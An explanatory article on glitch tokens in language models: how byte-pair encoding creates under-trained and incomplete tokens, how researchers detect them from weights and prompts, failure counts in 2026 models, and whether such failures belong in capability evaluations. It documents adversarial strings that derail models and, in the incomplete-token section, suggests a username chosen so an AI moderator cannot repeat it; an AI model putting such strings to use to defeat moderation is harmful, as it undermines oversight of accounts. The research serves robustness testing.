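# Whether adversarial glitch inputs should be excluded from chatbot capability evaluation

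## What is a glitch input, and why would a forecaster exclude it?

In February 2023 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published forecasts for the start of 2028. He gave a 30% chance that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of chatbots, would still be able to find "at least three semi-normal (ie not SolidGoldMagikarp style) situations" in which the most advanced language AIs make ridiculous errors that a human teenager would not make. The errors had to occur more than half the time someone asked the questions.

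A glitch input is an input that makes a model fail because of its form rather than its meaning. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of text that some earlier OpenAI models could not repeat back when asked. A person who has never seen the word before can copy it easily. Forecasters and designers of AI tests disagree over whether such failures should count when measuring what a chatbot can do.

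Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. Alexander probably named him because he has repeatedly published lists of easy questions that the latest language model gets wrong. A post on the community forum LessWrong, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, describes two of these lists. In January 2020 Marcus published simple problems that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, failed to solve, and two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then wrote fifteen new problems for GPT-3, and GPT-4 later solved most of those. GPT-4 had not yet come out when Alexander wrote, so his forecast was in effect about how long people would be able to find such questions.

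In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) stands by his earlier warning that language models lack reliability, though he grants that one can argue things are improving.

Alexander also put the question to a play-money prediction market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?*, where the price of shares in an outcome serves as a running estimate of its probability. The market's rule differs from the forecast in several details. For the market to resolve in Marcus's favour, he or someone else filling his role must find "three extremely obvious questions" that an average teenager could certainly answer, and a leading chatbot must fail them at least half the time. Errors that depend on "bizarre hacking-like tricks" do not count, and the rule gives the SolidGoldMagikarp token and its equivalents as an example. The forecast's test is whether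 the situation is fairly normal, while the market's is whether the questioner used a trick. These tests can give different results, since a user might paste in a troublesome string by accident. Traders later disputed what the market's exclusion covered.

### Tokens, vocabularies and embeddings

The rule uses the term "token", and the idea of a glitch depends on what a token is. A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into chunks from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each chunk, or token, with a number. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

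Willison (2023), in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, ran the sentence "The dog eats the apples" through the tokenizer of GPT-2 and got five tokens:

| Token | Number |
|---|---|
| "The" | 464 |
| " dog" | 3290 |
| " eats" | 25365 |
| " the" | 262 |
| " apples" | 22514 |

A word's token usually includes the space before the word, so careful writers put a space at the front of " SolidGoldMagikarp". Capitals matter too, so "The" and " the" are separate tokens with unrelated ID numbers.

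Tokenizers split longer or rarer words into pieces that depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* includes the example "antidisestablishmentarianism". The tokenizer for the original GPT-3 models splits it into five tokens, including "establishment". The one for GPT-4o splits it into six, because it divides "establishment" into "est" and "ablishment". A string that is a single token for one model can therefore be several for another, and a failure that depends on the split may affect only the models that share a tokenizer.

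The number is only a label, and its size has no useful meaning. The model uses it to look up the token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in every later calculation. Embeddings start out more or less random, and training on a vast quantity of text adjusts them until tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar embeddings. When the model processes " dog", it has only that token's embedding and the surrounding tokens to work with. The letters d, o and g are not in the input, so the model has to learn the spelling indirectly, from training.

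This works well for most tokens because the training text contains many examples of them. But some tokens almost never appear in it. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, and their embeddings may carry almost no usable information.

A glitch token is a token that makes a model misread, garble or evade an otherwise simple request. Willison's favourite is " davidjl". When the prompt engineer Riley Goodside asked GPT-4 to repeat that string, it replied with a different string of four letters. Goodside then asked how many letters the username "davidjl" had, and GPT-4 answered four, the length of the string it had substituted. GPT-4 could copy nearly any other short string, so the problem was this string rather than copying in general. Glitch tokens are only one kind of glitch input. Splitting ordinary text into tokens in an unusual way, for example, can also change what a model does with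 it.

### What benchmarks and forecasts measure

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. These tasks are often meant to represent real-world use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts. A capability forecast gives the probability that AI will be able to do something by a certain date. Readers can use that probability to plan and, once the date arrives, check how well the forecaster did. The report includes such forecasts because governments have to decide on policy before the evidence is complete.

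Both tools need a rule about what counts as a failure, and the part that says which failures do not count is the exclusion rule. It can matter a great deal because AI systems have what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" abilities, meaning the same system can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at a basic task. Bengio and colleagues also find that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, since tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Excluding awkward inputs may widen that gap, but a test filled with them may end up measuring something that few users ever meet.

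Capability is what a model can do on a kind of task when the input conveys the task properly, whereas robustness is how well its performance holds up when someone alters the inputs or chooses them to cause failure.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, show how to measure capability and robustness separately. They record a system's accuracy on a set of tasks, then run the tasks again with the instructions reworded to mean the same thing. Their score for robustness to wording is the second accuracy divided by the first, capped at 1. A system that solves 80 out of 100 tasks at first and 60 after the rewording scores 0.75. A system that solves 40 both times scores 1, though it is less capable. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, their umbrella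 term for robustness and several related properties. They left deliberate attacks out of the study, so their figures do not cover strings that somebody has searched for because they break a model.

A second distinction is between average-case and worst-case scores. An average-case score is the success rate on inputs sampled from what users would send, and a worst-case score is the success rate on inputs chosen by someone trying to make the model fail. A car can illustrate all four terms. Its speed on a dry road reflects its capability, and how well it keeps going on ice reflects its robustness. Its average-case score is the share of its owner's actual journeys in a year that it completes. Its worst-case score is the share it would complete if someone who wanted it to break down chose the road and the weather.

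*AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas that make the difference exact. Take *N* tasks, each in *M* altered versions, and let $s_{i,m}$ be 1 if the model succeeds at version *m* of task *i* and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{RobustSucc} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_{i,m}, \qquad \text{WorstSucc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{m} s_{i,m}.$$

RobustSucc is the plain average success rate over all versions of the tasks. WorstSucc counts a task as a success only if the model succeeds at every version of it. With ten tasks in ten versions each, a model that fails one version of every task has a RobustSucc of 90% and a WorstSucc of zero. If the ten failures are all on one task, both scores are 90%.

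Neither formula exactly matches the definitions above. The average reflects ordinary use only if the altered versions occur in the proportions in which users would send them. The minimum covers only a prepared list, whereas a determined critic can type anything, so the score against such a critic is at most that minimum.

The terms are not settled. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make a system act harmfully. That definition concerns a different problem from glitch inputs, though the market's phrase "hacking-like tricks" might bring it to mind. Jailbreaking is the use of prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards, so that it produces something it would otherwise refuse to, such as instructions for building a weapon. The more competent the answer, the worse the result.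 With a glitch input, the model fails at a harmless task. The techniques can overlap, since strange strings of characters may serve either purpose, but leaving glitch failures out of a capability score is no reason to leave jailbreaks out of a safety test.

### Why exclude them, and what else a forecaster could do

Alexander did not explain the exclusion, but the structure of the forecast suggests a reason for it. Marcus does not have to draw his questions at random, so he can try thousands and keep the three that the model gets wrong, a practice known as adversarial selection. This makes the forecast much closer to a worst-case test than to an average-case one, and a critic with no limits on the search would be very likely to find something. The forecast therefore needs conditions to limit the search. A teenager must be able to answer the question, and the chatbot must fail it more than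 half the time. Requiring repeated failure removes errors that come and go by chance, and it concerns what *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats as reliability, meaning consistent performance over time and across repetitions.

Glitch tokens can pass both filters, because any teenager can copy a string, and a model with no usable embedding for it may well get it wrong every time. Three leftover vocabulary entries could then decide the forecast, however good the model had become at everything else. Someone who wants to know whether chatbots will still make silly mistakes about everyday matters in 2028 would learn very little from that outcome.

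Marcus might consider the excluded failures relevant. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus recall in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that artificial general intelligence originally meant "robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks", and they object to claims that rest on benchmark scores. By that definition, a general intelligence has to be robust. A forecaster predicting particular abilities can use a narrower standard, but still has to decide how to treat failures that come from the form of an input.

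People who would exclude failures on glitch inputs think a capability score should cover only tasks that reach the model properly. They attribute a garbled string to the tokenizer and the training data, and leave it out of the score.

Opponents of exclusion argue that glitch failures should count because the user deals with the whole product and gets a wrong answer to an easy question, whatever the cause. They see exclusion as a way of making the model look better than it is.

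Evaluators can also leave glitch inputs out of the main capability score and publish the results on them beside it as a measure of robustness. Readers can then decide how much weight to give each figure for their intended use.

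## Why does a single token make a chatbot fail?

A single token can make a chatbot fail if it is in the tokenizer's vocabulary but almost never appeared in the model's training data. This can happen because developers choose the vocabulary by running a program over one collection of text, then train the model, often on a different collection. A string can be common in the first collection and absent from the second.

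### How a username becomes a token

Most language models use a vocabulary made by byte-pair encoding, which *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto standard. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often.

Suppose a developer has only 32 words of text, partly from a forum where someone with the username "zoqi" posts a lot. The text contains "the" 12 times, "zoqi" 9 times, "then" 5 times, "she" 3 times, "zoo" twice and "qi" once. The vocabulary begins as the nine letters in these words. The program counts every pair of neighbouring letters and finds that the most common is "h" followed by "e", which occurs 20 times. It adds "he" to the vocabulary as a single unit and counts again.

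| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "h" + "e" | 20 | "he" |
| 2 | "t" + "he" | 17 | "the" |
| 3 | "z" + "o" | 11 | "zo" |
| 4 | "q" + "i" | 10 | "qi" |
| 5 | "zo" + "qi" | 9 | "zoqi" |

After five merges, the vocabulary has 14 entries, including the username "zoqi". The next merge would be "the" + "n", so "zoqi" gets its own token before the ordinary word "then" does. Byte-pair encoding is based only on frequency, and one busy user can make a string frequent.

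When the tokenizer later splits new text, it applies the same merges in the same order. It therefore always turns "zoqi" into one token.

Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values, and an English letter takes up one byte. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a language model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, gives the rule as a formula:

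$$(s_a, s_b) = \underset{(s_i, s_j)}{\arg\max}\ \text{Freq}(s_i, s_j, C), \qquad V_{k+1} = V_k \cup \{s_a s_b\}$$

Here *C* is the collection of text and $V_k$ is the vocabulary after *k* merges. The first part picks the most frequent pair, and the second adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. The developers started with the 256 bytes and three special markers, and kept merging until the vocabulary had 8,192 entries.

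The glitch token " davidjl" probably entered OpenAI's vocabulary the same way as "zoqi". In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison points to a Reddit user called davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards one post at a time. Researchers can also work backwards from a vocabulary to its sources. Common strings become tokens whatever text the developer uses, but *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows that rare tokens can reveal whether that text included a particular dataset.

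### Why the model can neither read nor write the token

Suppose the developer trains the model on novels that never contain the name "zoqi". At each training step, the model reads a passage and predicts every next token, and the training program adjusts the numbers that led to the predictions. Those numbers include the embedding of "the" whenever "the" is in the passage, so the program adjusts that embedding a vast number of times.

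The embedding of "zoqi" is never used during training, so it keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developer uses weight decay, a common technique that scales down the model's numbers by a tiny fraction at every step. If that fraction is $\delta$, the embedding has $(1-\delta)^n$ of its original length after *n* steps. With $\delta = 0.00001$ and 500,000 steps, less than 1% of the length is left.

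The model also has trouble writing the token. To choose the next token, it scores every token by comparing its internal state with that token's output embedding, a second list of numbers. Training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others. Since "zoqi" never comes next, training only lowers its score.

When a user types "Please repeat zoqi", the model receives an embedding that holds almost no information, and the right answer is a token it has learned never to produce. It could in principle spell the name with smaller tokens such as "z" and "o", but its training text didn't include the spelling.

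### How Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found such tokens by accident while studying how GPT models arrange their embeddings, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were taking part in SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, at the time.

Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means clustering to sort the tokens into a chosen number of groups. The algorithm places a centre for each group, assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps. Tokens with related meanings tended to end up together. To see what each group had in common, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest its centre, expecting a typical member.

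The same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept turning up nearest the centres of different groups of token embeddings, though they rarely belonged to those groups. Rumbelow and Watkins first suspected, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings. They then found that many of them were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary as GPT-2 and GPT-3, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest.

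The strings probably kept appearing because the members of a group are scattered widely around its centre, so a token near the overall average can be closer to that centre than any member is.

The researchers found little when they searched the web for the strings, so they asked ChatGPT about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and tried them on davinci-instruct-beta, an older GPT-3 model whose settings they could control. The replies included insults, jokes, unrelated words, and evasions such as "I can't hear you."

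| Token | Model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | ChatGPT | "distribute" |
| " TheNitromeFan" | ChatGPT | "182" |
| " DevOnline" | davinci-instruct-beta | "dog" |
| "StreamerBot" | davinci-instruct-beta | "You're a jerk." |
| "MpServer" | davinci-instruct-beta | "We are not amused." |

Rumbelow and Watkins counted such tokens by asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A program compared each reply with the original string, ignoring differences such as capital letters, and ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. The researchers gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to copy each list as accurately as possible. This left 374 problem tokens, or about 0.7% of the vocabulary.

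They called about 133 of these tokens "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". A "merely confused" token is usually part of a familiar word and rarely appears alone. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". It could produce these strings inside the full word, so the failure looks more like overcorrection than an inability to read the token. The market's exclusion clearly covers " SolidGoldMagikarp" but may not cover "bsite".

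Many of the weird tokens also produced varying answers at temperature 0. At this setting a model always chooses the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. Yet when Rumbelow and Watkins had davinci-instruct-beta repeat " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". A forecast that counts only errors made more than half the time could miss this failure, because the model fails every time but no single wrong answer makes up half of its replies.

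OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, so the best-known example had stopped working there in the same month that Alexander used it in his forecast. The older models still behaved strangely in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models.

Rumbelow and Watkins showed that certain tokens reliably derail these models, and that many of those tokens sit near the average embedding in GPT-J. Because many of the strings looked like leftovers from online shops, game logs and Reddit, they guessed that the text used to build the tokenizer had included such pages while the model's more carefully chosen training text had left them out. They had no good argument for why this would put a token near the average, and in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the odd tokens tended to be unusually far from it. They also guessed that the answers varied because of rounding errors,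 which could change which reply the model gave when several were almost equally probable.

Other evidence soon supported the main guess. According to a press report quoted in *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023), Watkins traced several of the strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " davidjl", to people who post in r/counting. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* links some of the names to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a chart of its most prolific posters.

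*Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* tests the link between rarity and glitch behavior more directly. Its author counted how many of the 20,610 files in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, contained each GPT-2 token. Most of the rarest tokens the author tried behaved as glitch tokens, and most of the known glitch tokens were rare.

The fault also seems to start in the first and longest stage of training. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* compares GPT-3 models with versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each original model's odd responses correlated with those of its later version, closely enough that the author could trace several later versions to their originals.

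### Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to look for signs of how much training each token received, because a list of strange replies cannot show this. The method first sets aside tokens that no text can produce and tokens that hold incomplete characters. It then ranks the rest by how untrained their embeddings look and checks the most suspicious 2% by prompting the model.

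The ranking depends on how the model stores its embeddings. Many models keep separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens. An unused token's input embedding then stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, $\lVert E_{\text{in},i} \rVert$, and treat the shortest as the most suspicious.

Other models use one list for both purposes, and every training step changes all of it. Land and Bartolo then use the fact that training lowers the scores of all unused tokens in much the same way, which moves their embeddings in a common direction. They estimate this direction by averaging the embeddings of tokens that they know to be unused, such as spare entries in the vocabulary:

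$$\bar{e} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_m}{m}$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_m$ are the output embeddings of the *m* tokens known to be unused. The indicator measures how far the output embedding $w_i$ of any token *i* points away from this average:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot \bar{e}}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert \bar{e} \rVert}$$

$C_i$ is 0 when a token's vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens and 1 when it is at a right angle to them, so a low value suggests that the token is under-trained.

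To test a suspected token, Land and Bartolo use repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They count the token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

Land and Bartolo could check the ranking against real counts for OLMo because its developers had published its training data. The indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo with nearly its entire vocabulary, more than nine in ten of the tokens that failed were in the top 2% of the ranking.

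"Fishing for Magikarp" tested 24 models and found under-trained tokens in every one, typically making up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
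| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

These figures are probably too low for some models, because Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2% of tokens in their ranking. In Qwen1.5 32B, more than four in five of those tokens failed, so there may well be others further down the ranking.

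The first four models in the table give the best evidence that mismatched data causes the problem. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has about three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX has a new tokenizer built from the model's own training dataset, and only 10 of its tokens are under-trained. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has 178. The models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the pattern is what we would expect if mismatched data were the cause.

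Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, though both models have the same token. Whether a string is a glitch token therefore depends on the model as well as the tokenizer, so a list of banned strings made for one model may be wrong for another.

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by building each tokenizer from text similar to the model's training data. But Alqahtani and colleagues find that many developers reuse an existing tokenizer by default, which recreates the mismatch.

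Sometimes a single document is enough to put a string into the vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published their tokenizer's data, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of the tokenizer's under-trained tokens to individual documents. One document repeated a very long variable name made of dummy Latin text. Another, a program file listing solutions to a word game, produced several tokens for Swiss German dialects.

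Byte-pair encoding can also create under-trained tokens when the tokenizer's training text matches the model's, because it keeps every intermediate piece, even one that later occurs almost only inside a longer token. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090. The tokenizer uses the longer entry whenever the username appears, so the shorter one seldom appears in the model's training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues (2026) that leftovers of this kind make up roughly 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers. Most of them are probably harmless in practice, because ordinary text seldom produces them.

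The method's 1% threshold is strict, so a token can pass the check and still cause errors. The method also needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. For those models, Land and Bartolo had to guess likely strings from related tokenizers and test them by prompting, and they still found failures in several commercial chatbots.

### What later work has built on this method

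Miyashita also looks for glitch tokens in the weights, but uses only the output embeddings and does no prompting. The method splits the table of output embeddings into its main directions and measures how strongly each token takes part in them. It flags tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average. These make up 4.9% of the vocabulary in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B.

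These percentages are higher than most of Land and Bartolo's, but they cover suspected glitch tokens, not confirmed ones. Some of the flagged entries are spare slots that the developers reserved, and others may be rare but legitimate tokens. The method did find one token that Japanese users had already reported as a glitch in GPT-OSS-120B.

In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) used the embedding lengths of the 256 single-byte tokens to estimate how often each had occurred in training, instead of searching for under-trained tokens. They studied four open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, both from 2026.

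Zhang and colleagues first needed to know what an embedding looks like when training hasn't touched it. Developers often add a few empty rows to the embedding table to round up its size, and no text can select these rows. In Qwen3.8-27B, the empty rows have a typical length of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The team then measured how often ordinary tokens occur in 540 megabytes of public text, plotted these frequencies against the lengths of the tokens' embeddings, and used the curve to estimate each byte's frequency from the length of its embedding.

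The results were clearest for bytes the models had never seen. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values. In all four models, exactly those 13 showed no sign of training. This suggests that checking embeddings is still a good way to find untrained tokens in 2026.

Estimating how often a model saw the other bytes was harder. The estimate came within about 12% of the figure from public text for MiniMax and within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B, but it was too low by a factor of 50 or more for the other two models. More frequent tokens have longer embeddings, but in some models the most frequent tokens have shorter ones, so a medium length can mean either a rare token or a very common one. The true frequencies are also uncertain because the companies have not published their training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method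 only for rough estimates, with a separate curve for each model.

### Tokens that contain part of a character

A token that the model has seen often can also cause failures. UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter, and three for most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Byte-pair encoding doesn't take account of where characters begin and end, so it sometimes creates a token that stops partway through one. Such a token forms readable text only when combined with another that supplies the missing bytes.

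*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that these incomplete tokens made up about 1% of each of five vocabularies. Llama 3.1, for example, has 1,224 of them among its 128,000 tokens.

They suspected that a model learns to interpret an incomplete token only beside its usual neighbours. To test this, they paired incomplete tokens that together form valid text but mix writing systems, which makes the pairs very unlikely to occur in training data. They called these pairs improbable bigrams. One is "サーミ能", which combines Japanese letters with a Chinese character. The tokenizer splits it inside "ミ", so the first token ends with two of that letter's three bytes and the second begins with the third.

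To rule out under-training as the cause, Jang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and took incomplete tokens only from the better-trained half. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with similar amounts of training. They then tested each phrase with four prompts that should lead a model to repeat it, and counted a failure only if the model got all four wrong.

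| Model | Failures on improbable bigrams | Failures on pairs of complete tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% |

The percentages come from 100 pairs per model, except for Mistral Nemo, which had 71. The gap is large in all five models, and in four of them failures became less common when Jang and colleagues split the same phrases at character boundaries. Incomplete tokens therefore seem to be a separate cause of glitches, and an exclusion rule that mentioned only under-trained tokens would miss incomplete ones.

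However, people don't typically write these pairs. Jang and colleagues chose them because they were improbable, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary Japanese or Chinese text. A user could still write one on purpose. Jang and colleagues suggest that someone might choose such a string as a username so that an AI moderator could not repeat the name correctly when trying to act against the account.

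It is unclear whether current models still fail this test. Jang and colleagues presented the work at a conference in November 2025, but they tested models from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat on models from 2026. The problem could still occur, because the Qwen, MiniMax and MiniCPM models that Zhang and colleagues examined all use byte-level tokenizers.

Some evidence suggests that models also make mistakes when they write characters byte by byte. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes 51 cases in which a model rated the correct continuation as more likely but still produced a wrong byte. In all eight cases that began with one particular first byte of Japanese characters, the model followed it with the same wrong byte.

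Developers can avoid incomplete tokens by stopping byte-pair encoding from merging across character boundaries, or by removing such tokens from the vocabulary. They have to do this before training, because the model learns embeddings for the vocabulary it starts with.

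## Which glitches have been documented since, and do they persist in 2026?

Glitch tokens still occur in models released in 2026. Since February 2023, users have found them in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5, and researchers have counted thousands of failing tokens in each of several recent open models. But some of the best-known newer failures don't involve rare tokens. One follows a message that breaks off after a dash, and another follows a plain question about an emoji.

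### New vocabularies bring new tokens

" SolidGoldMagikarp" stopped being a problem for OpenAI's newer chatbots when the company changed its tokenizer. The vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, twice as many as the earlier one, and the new tokenizer splits the name into five common pieces: " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp". But the new vocabulary had its own rare entries and still included " davidjl".

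In May 2023, *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens* examined 28,000 vocabulary entries and found 49 that ChatGPT typically couldn't repeat, or about 0.2%. The author pasted lists of 200 tokens into the free version of ChatGPT, asked it to repeat each list, and used a program to find the strings missing from the reply. The author then asked about each missing token separately, including two requests to repeat it in fresh conversations. The true share is higher, because the search left out most fragments of words.

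Many of the 49 came from computer code, such as " YYSTACK" and " JSBracketAccess". ChatGPT often sent a blank reply, or stopped at the point where the token should have appeared. It read eleven of the tokens as a different word almost every time. When a commenter asked it to copy "LukeSkywalkerisablytyped", which contains the token "ablytyped", it wrote "LukeSkywalkerisPlainOldData".

The author also ran each token ten times at temperature 0 on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of the model for developers. " ForCanBeConverted" produced a different message every time. The model correctly returned four tokens that ChatGPT had failed on, so even two closely related products could differ on the same string.

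Three of the tokens were adjacent in the vocabulary: "useRal", "useRalative" and "useRalativeImagePath". The author couldn't explain such triplets, but the two shorter tokens are probably left over from byte-pair encoding, like " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary. Few people would type any of these strings in conversation, but a programmer could easily paste one in with a block of code.

OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o in May 2024. Its roughly 200,000 tokens include about a hundred Chinese phrases about lotteries, and others from gambling and adult websites. GPT-4o failed on many of them. When asked to translate " 亚历山大发", which contains the Chinese form of "Alexander", it described the string as the Abkhaz word for "yes". Someone translating a spam message or moderating a forum could encounter these tokens by accident.

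The same junk tokens were still causing errors more than a year later, because OpenAI kept the vocabulary for GPT-5. It also used the vocabulary for gpt-oss, a pair of open models released in 2025. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes the models' tokenizer as an extension of GPT-4o's. Anyone can inspect the embeddings of an open model, pick out suspicious tokens and try them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat one such token, the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 instead wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

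GPT-5 also had trouble translating a set of 49 Chinese tokens. It failed all four attempts on about two in five of them. Claude 4 translated all of them correctly, so the phrases weren't too hard for a language model of that period. Many of these tokens have unusually long embeddings in gpt-oss, so searching for short embeddings, which finds glitch tokens in many other models, would miss them.

Other companies' models have the same problem. In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* described a search through two Chinese models' vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Willison (2025), in a short post of the same title, describes the basic test of telling the model to repeat a string and write nothing else. DeepSeek's models misread " Nameeee" as emoji or a mathematical expression.

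They also completed fragments of words, turning "VERTISEMENT" into "ADVERTISEMENT" and "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY". GPT-4o also has trouble with "CHANTABILITY" and has spelled it "Chanceability". The fragment probably got into both vocabularies from software licences, which often print a disclaimer about "merchantability" in capitals. Users would hardly ever send the fragment on its own.

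### How many tokens fail in 2026 models

The most direct evidence about current models comes from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten open models on every token in their own vocabularies. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it, and count its characters, and a token was classed as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The table shows five of the models, the first three of which date from 2026. The repetition percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

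| Model | Vocabulary | Failed at least one task | Failed to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 (11.9%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 36,045 (13.8%) | 21,740 (8.3%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 20,444 (13.2%) | 12,204 (7.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 15,878 (12.4%) | 10,049 (7.8%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 6,240 (19.5%) | 3,058 (9.6%) |

These shares are many times larger than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically found in older models, but the two studies counted differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the problem has grown. Land and Bartolo counted only tokens that a model would almost never write. Tang and colleagues counted a token after a single wrong answer, and their repetition task required an exact match, so a model could fail by dropping a token's leading space. Models also make mistakes when spelling or counting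 the letters of ordinary words. Tang and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have corrected some of the errors.

But the failures extend beyond the quiz. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 failing tokens for each of five models and tested them in more practical tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text exactly, and completing a name in computer code. For 71% of the tokens, the model failed at least one task.

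An ordinary programmer could easily run into one of the documented glitch tokens, "fortawesome", which differs from "fort awesome" by one space. The model described a library of icons for websites when the user included the space, but a game about building forts when the user left it out.

Tang and colleagues tested only open models, so their counts don't cover the leading products of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They cite earlier reports about GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 as evidence that glitch tokens persist in those products. The GPT-5 report is about glitch tokens, but the Opus 5 report is about a message made of ordinary words and a dash. The GPT-6 report is a bug report from OpenAI's developer forum entitled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop", and such a loop can start without any unusual token in the input.

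### The unfinished message that confused Claude Opus 5

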